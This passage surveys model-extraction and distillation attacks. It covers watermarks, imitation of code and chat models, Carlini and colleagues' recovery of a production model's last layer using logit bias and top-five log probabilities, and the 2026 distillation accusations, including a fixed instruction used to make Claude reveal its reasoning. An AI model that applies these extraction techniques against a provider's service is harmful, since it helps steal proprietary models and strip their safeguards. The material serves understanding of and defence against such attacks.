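The watermark also appeared in copies that started from a pretrained model, and in copies made by sending legal texts or TED talks to a translation model trained on other material. It was still detectable when only 10% of the translations used to train a copy came from the service and the rest came from people.

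Automatic scores understate the damage to the writing. One marked summary contained the phrase "a outstanding deal of individual variability", where the replacement word broke both the idiom and the grammar. A customer would notice this error, but it hardly changes the overall score.

An attacker might also notice the substitutions, because a service that writes "outstanding" wherever most people write "great" produces unusual word counts. Anyone with enough of its answers could compare them with ordinary English and replace the suspicious words before training. Converting everything to one spelling is even easier. He and colleagues did not test these countermeasures, and they left fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of the copy's network) to later work. All the results above come from the method's inventors.

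### Customers and attackers ask for the same thing

He and colleagues argue that a provider has to treat all customers alike because it can't reliably identify the malicious ones. If so, any error it adds to mislead an attacker also reaches customers who send similar inputs.

Random errors may harm customers more than attackers. A customer who asks about one review gets the full error, while an attacker who trains a copy on thousands of answers averages the errors out, as happened when Xu and colleagues added noise to their own sentiment model. To do lasting harm to a copy, the errors have to follow a pattern, as they do in Prediction Poisoning, but patterned errors may also push a customer's results consistently in one direction.

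Attackers may differ from honest users in how many queries they send. Recovering weights or copying with a generator can take millions of queries, which is slow, expensive and conspicuous, so a limit on each account could make these attacks impractical. But some text classifiers can be copied fairly well with only a few hundred queries, and many honest businesses send more than that in a day.

*How to Steer Your Adversary* recommends combining altered answers with watermarks, so that one may work where the other fails. A patient attacker could still avoid most of the defences by sending real film reviews or bird photographs no faster than an ordinary customer would, and training only on the top label. Rounding the probabilities, or altering them without changing the top label, would not affect this attacker, and a filter for unusual inputs would find little to flag. The provider would have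 to rely on a watermark, which no one could check for until the attacker sold the copy or put it online.

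## Which early results held for large language models, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the models that researchers copied before 2023 performed one task, such as identifying birds, judging reviews or translating sentences. Commercial large language models perform thousands of tasks, and few attackers could afford to train a copy of the same size. Some researchers therefore tried to copy a single skill. Others trained smaller models on a large model's answers on a wide range of subjects, and others went back to solving equations for the parameters. By 2026, American companies were accusing Chinese competitors of copying their models with millions of queries.

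### Copying the ability to write code

Li and colleagues tried to copy only a large model's ability to work with code. Their main target was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that anyone could query for a fee. They made the copies by fine-tuning two public models pretrained on code, CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and CodeBERT (125 million). Training took an average of about five and a half hours on one machine with four graphics processors.

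The copies learned three tasks: writing Python from an English description (2,000 queries), translating Java into C# (10,000) and summarising a piece of code in a sentence (8,000). The attacker took the inputs from public datasets and queried the target in three styles. A zero-shot query contained only the instruction and the input, while an in-context query added a few solved examples. In the third style, the attacker asked the target to think step by step, then sent its reasoning back and asked for a final answer. Before training the copies, the attacker discarded any code that a parser rejected and any summary that was too long or too short.

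The table gives the best result from the three styles, using BLEU scores for summaries and CodeBLEU scores for code. CodeBLEU also runs from 0 to 100, and compares a program with a reference program by its words, its grammatical structure and the way data move through it.

| Task | Target | CodeT5 copy | CodeBERT copy | CodeT5 trained on the public dataset's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Python | 27.51 | 24.84 | 18.61 | 11.53 |
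| Java to C# | 69.15 | 72.19 | 68.58 | 27.21 |
| Code to summary | 12.90 | 17.72 | 14.09 | 17.25 |

Li and colleagues report that the copies beat the target by 10.33% on average. Their scores for CodeT5 give nearly the same average gain, 10.7%. The CodeT5 copies scored 10% lower than the target at writing Python, 4% higher at translation and 37% higher at summaries. Without the summaries, they scored about 3% lower on average. The CodeBERT copies scored 8% below the target on average.

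The gain on summaries is weak evidence of greater skill. The reference summary of one function was "Patch a resource." The target wrote a longer sentence about checking access, showing the context and updating the data. A programmer might find that more useful, but it shares few words with the reference. Li and colleagues attribute the target's low score to its wordiness. CodeT5 also scored 17.25 without any queries, after training on the summaries that came with the attacker's dataset, so the target's answers added only half a point.

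CodeBLEU has a similar weakness. It compares programs without running them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that two programs that do the same thing can get a low score. The 10.33% therefore measures how closely the answers resembled those in the test collections. Xu and colleagues had shown that a copy can beat a translation service on one kind of text, but this comparison does not show the same for code.

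The target's answers helped much more on the other two tasks, more than doubling CodeT5's scores. On translation, this gain depended on the style of the query. Copies trained on zero-shot answers scored 36.31, while those trained on answers to in-context queries, which included solved examples, scored 72.19. The examples probably showed the target what kind of C# the test expected. They also made each query longer and therefore more expensive. For summaries, going from one example to four raised the copy's score from 14.20 to 17.72 but nearly quadrupled the cost.

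Adversarial examples still transferred from the copy, though not often. Li and colleagues used a CodeT5 or CodeBERT copy to find the parts of a program that most affected its summary, then rewrote those parts in ways meant to preserve what the program did. In a function that checks for palindromes, they misled the target by replacing the variable x with x*x/x, although this expression fails when x is zero. The target wrongly summarized 9.5% of up to 90 such programs in all three attempts, compared with 1.11% for the best earlier method. The equivalent rates for handwritten digits had often exceeded 80%.

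### Did earlier attackers need inside knowledge?

Li and colleagues present their attack as more practical than earlier ones because the attacker knows nothing about the target's internals or training data. In a table of earlier work, they wrongly mark Knockoff Nets as requiring knowledge of the target's architecture. Orekondy and colleagues treated the architecture as unknown in that paper and made copies with several different designs. The table also lists an academic model as the target of Knockoff Nets and omits the commercial face-analysis service that Orekondy and colleagues also copied.

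Li and colleagues' attacker had datasets, complete with answers, for exactly the three tasks under test, whereas the attacker in Knockoff Nets did not know what the target's outputs meant. Li and colleagues still showed that an attacker can copy part of a much larger model without knowing its design, which agrees with the earlier results on images and translation. The same procedure worked on a second OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which cost a tenth as much to query. The CodeT5 copies of that model scored 22.85, 67.40 and 16.51 on the three tasks.

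### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Copying everything a chatbot can do is a much larger task than copying its translations from Java. In early 2023, several groups released free chatbots trained on ChatGPT's answers, and many claimed to have nearly caught up with ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers said it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims.

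They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, an openly available language model from Meta. Their main dataset contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, along with 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They did not need to query ChatGPT for this dataset because users had already published enough of its answers.

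About 70 paid crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The prompts did not cover programming, which the workers could not have judged reliably.

However, training on the ChatGPT conversations did not improve accuracy on any of the standard tests that Gudibande and colleagues used, and in some cases reduced it. The tests were exam questions in many subjects, short programming problems and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Adding more conversations did not help, but using a larger base model did.

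They then tried copying one skill. They gave ChatGPT examples from Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 similar questions with short answers. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT itself scored 31.

| Base model | Without imitation | Trained on general conversations | Trained on the 6,000 factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

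Training on the 6,000 factual questions closed about two thirds of the larger model's gap to ChatGPT. But the test counts an answer as right only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that has learned to chat may lose points for wordy answers even when it knows the facts. Models trained on the questions also learned to give the short answers that score well on this test. Narrow training probably did help, but some of the difference between the last two columns may come from answer format.

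The crowd workers were responding largely to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untrained LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time. The copy also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone. In one example, both models explained the advantages of a machine-learning method in the same format, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the copy's was completely wrong.

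Unrelated photographs had been enough to copy a bird classifier, probably because even the labels it gave to pictures of kitchens depended on its boundaries between species. A chatbot's answers on one topic reveal much less about what it would say on another. ChatGPT's answer to a question about cooking contains almost nothing about who sang a particular song, and a copy can't learn a fact that never appears in its training data.

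The copies of BERT services that Krishna and colleagues built depended heavily on the base model, and Gudibande and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion for chatbots. They argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it to use that knowledge. Training a model to repeat facts it does not know may teach it to guess.

The copies did learn some of ChatGPT's caution. As they trained on more conversations, they produced less toxic text and declined some requests much as ChatGPT would. Anthropic argued in 2026 that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep such safeguards. Both may be right, because ShareGPT's conversations included refusals, while someone who collects only answers about code or mathematics gets very few refusals and can delete them.

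### Copying the reasoning as well as the answer

Newer language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a copy more to learn from. If an attacker asks for 17 × 24 and the target replies only "408", the reply provides one correct product as training data. A reply that also shows 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408 demonstrates a method that works for other numbers. Training uses the same loss as it did for translation services, summed over every token of the reasoning.

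Li and colleagues found in 2023 that asking text-davinci-003 to think step by step helped their imitation attack only slightly. Their CodeT5 copy scored 24.84 at writing Python when trained on the step-by-step replies, compared with 23.67 when trained on replies to in-context queries. They read 150 of the step-by-step replies for each task. On summaries, only seven contained a meaningful explanation, and most of the rest gave the final answer twice. However, they also cite earlier research in which reasoning from a large model made small models good at one task but reduced their general ability.

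Later research supports that distinction between narrow and general copying. Diao, Gai and colleagues (*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, 2026) describe substantial gains from distilling one capability, such as mathematics, programming or step-by-step reasoning. Copying a model's general ability to follow instructions typically takes far more data, because the queries must cover many subjects. They therefore expect an attacker to use a query budget to copy one valuable skill.

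This makes the outlook less pessimistic than it seemed in 2023, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results. Gudibande and colleagues had used fairly weak base models and trained them only to imitate ChatGPT's answers. They noted that an attacker might do better by using the target to judge the copy's own attempts, and that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's behaviour. A large laboratory that trains its own base models, and queries a rival's model only for difficult programming or reasoning tasks, is in a much stronger position than someone fine-tuning LLaMA on chat logs.

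### Recovering one layer of a commercial model

Direct recovery of parameters had worked only on small networks, by methods that do not suit a commercial language model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) started with the last layer instead of the first, because the last layer of a language model is linear.

Before it chooses a token, the model holds a list of h numbers that represents the text so far. Here h is the model's width. The last layer, W, converts this list g into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary:

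logits = W · g

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width, h. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of the LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. This difference limits how the logits can vary across prompts, and an attacker can work out h from that limit.

In a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, one prompt might give the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and another (0, 1, 1, −1). Every further prompt must then give a mixture of these two lists. A third prompt might give (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. An attacker who keeps sending prompts finds only two independent lists, so h is 2. With a real model, rounding makes the mixtures slightly inexact, so the attacker looks for the point at which the independent part suddenly shrinks to almost nothing.

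An attacker can also recover W from the same lists, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. Multiplying W by such a matrix and g by its inverse leaves every logit unchanged, so the attacker can't tell the two versions apart.

Commercial services did not return all the logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's logit. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to bring unlikely tokens into the top five. Suppose the most likely token has a logit of 12 and another token has 5. A bias of 10 raises the second to 15, and if all other tokens have negligible probability, the service reports about −3.05 for the first and −0.05 for the second. The difference is −3, and adding back the bias of 10 gives 7, the true gap between the logits. One query can measure four tokens against the most likely one this way.

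OpenAI permitted the attack on five of its models and confirmed the recovered widths. The researchers recovered the whole layer only for the two oldest models and estimated the cost of doing so for the others.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
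| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers allowed for the unknown matrix and found that the weights they had recovered for ada and babbage were almost identical to the real ones. They then deleted the data.

In LLaMA 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, this layer contains 131 million of about seven billion parameters, or roughly 2%. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach the layers below it, because those layers are not linear, and they do not think anyone could immediately exploit the layer they recovered. The width is useful to a competitor mainly because it hints at the model's total size, which companies had kept secret.

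OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper recommends, among other defenses, refusing queries that both set a bias and request probabilities, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities would not stop the attack, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the gap between that token's logit and the highest one. This is Lowd and Meek's 2005 halving search applied to a language model. The best version without probabilities took 3.7 queries per logit, while the attack with probabilities measured four logits per query.

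The early finding that a model's parameters can leak through its interface holds for large language models, but only for one layer and only where the interface offers suitable controls. Carlini and colleagues left open whether such leaks are more dangerous than plain distillation, which needs no special controls.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek of distilling its models, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model had shocked the industry. OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In parts of the letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies had reached its models through third-party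 routers and unauthorised resellers. It also claimed that they had moved from collecting written reasoning to combining generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences between answers.

Anthropic published its own accusations on 23 February, saying that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic κατηγορεί κινεζικά εργαστήρια για κλοπή δεδομένων* (2026), a Greek news report, says Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that, while it was monitoring MiniMax, the company moved half of its traffic to a new Claude model soon after the model's release.

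A later Anthropic report named seven laboratories, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic alleged that Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every query to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

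Not all of the exchange counts are comparable with the query budgets of earlier attacks. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing about 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude in ten days and presenting the answers as Moonshot's own. If that happened, Moonshot was primarily reselling Claude, and it was an imitation attack only if Moonshot also kept the answers and trained on them.

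The US government added its own accusations on 8 September 2026. In the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies name Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets, as well as Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

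The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. They list GPT-5 among the American models, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

China has publicly rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered a request for comment when Fox News covered Anthropic's first allegations in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

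### What the accusers could and could not know

A provider can count the queries it receives, so Anthropic is well placed to know that someone sent millions through suspicious accounts. Identifying the sender takes more inference. Anthropic said it relied on shared internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure that differed sharply from that of ordinary customers. In Moonshot's case, according to InfoCom, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't check it without the records.

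It is harder to establish whether the answers were used to train a particular model, because the training happens on someone else's computers. Heavy use of a chatbot for programming can look similar whether the customer wants finished code or training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build internal training infrastructure. The public allegations rest on the accusers' own records. A watermark in the answers could provide independent evidence if outsiders found it in a suspected copy, as He and colleagues had proposed for translation services.

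Even if a company trained on Claude's answers, the effect on its model could be large or small. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but Anthropic could not quantify them precisely. Jagielski and colleagues had measured this effect on image classifiers by training the same network with and without the target's answers, but only the accused companies could run that comparison on their own models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much the wider Chinese industry depends on distillation.

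The accusers also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic competes with the companies it named and has long supported restrictions on exports to China. These interests are a reason to seek outside confirmation, but they don't make the claims false. Computer Weekly points out that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Chinese model Kimi K2.5, among others, to generate early training data.

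If Anthropic's February figures are right, the attackers had learned to avoid the simplest defences. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account over weeks or months, a number an ordinary customer could easily send. Newer defences therefore work across accounts. Liu and colleagues compare batches of traffic with normal use. In their tests, they caught every batch made up entirely of attack queries, but only 59% of those in which one query in 20 was an attack. Diao and colleagues instead use the same randomness to answer similar questions from different accounts, so that extra accounts yield fewer new answers.

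Neither method would catch a developer who buys logs of other people's conversations with the model and never queries it. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers have also been buying such logs, from conversations held through legitimate accounts. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues built most of their dataset from similar conversations, which ShareGPT users had shared for free.
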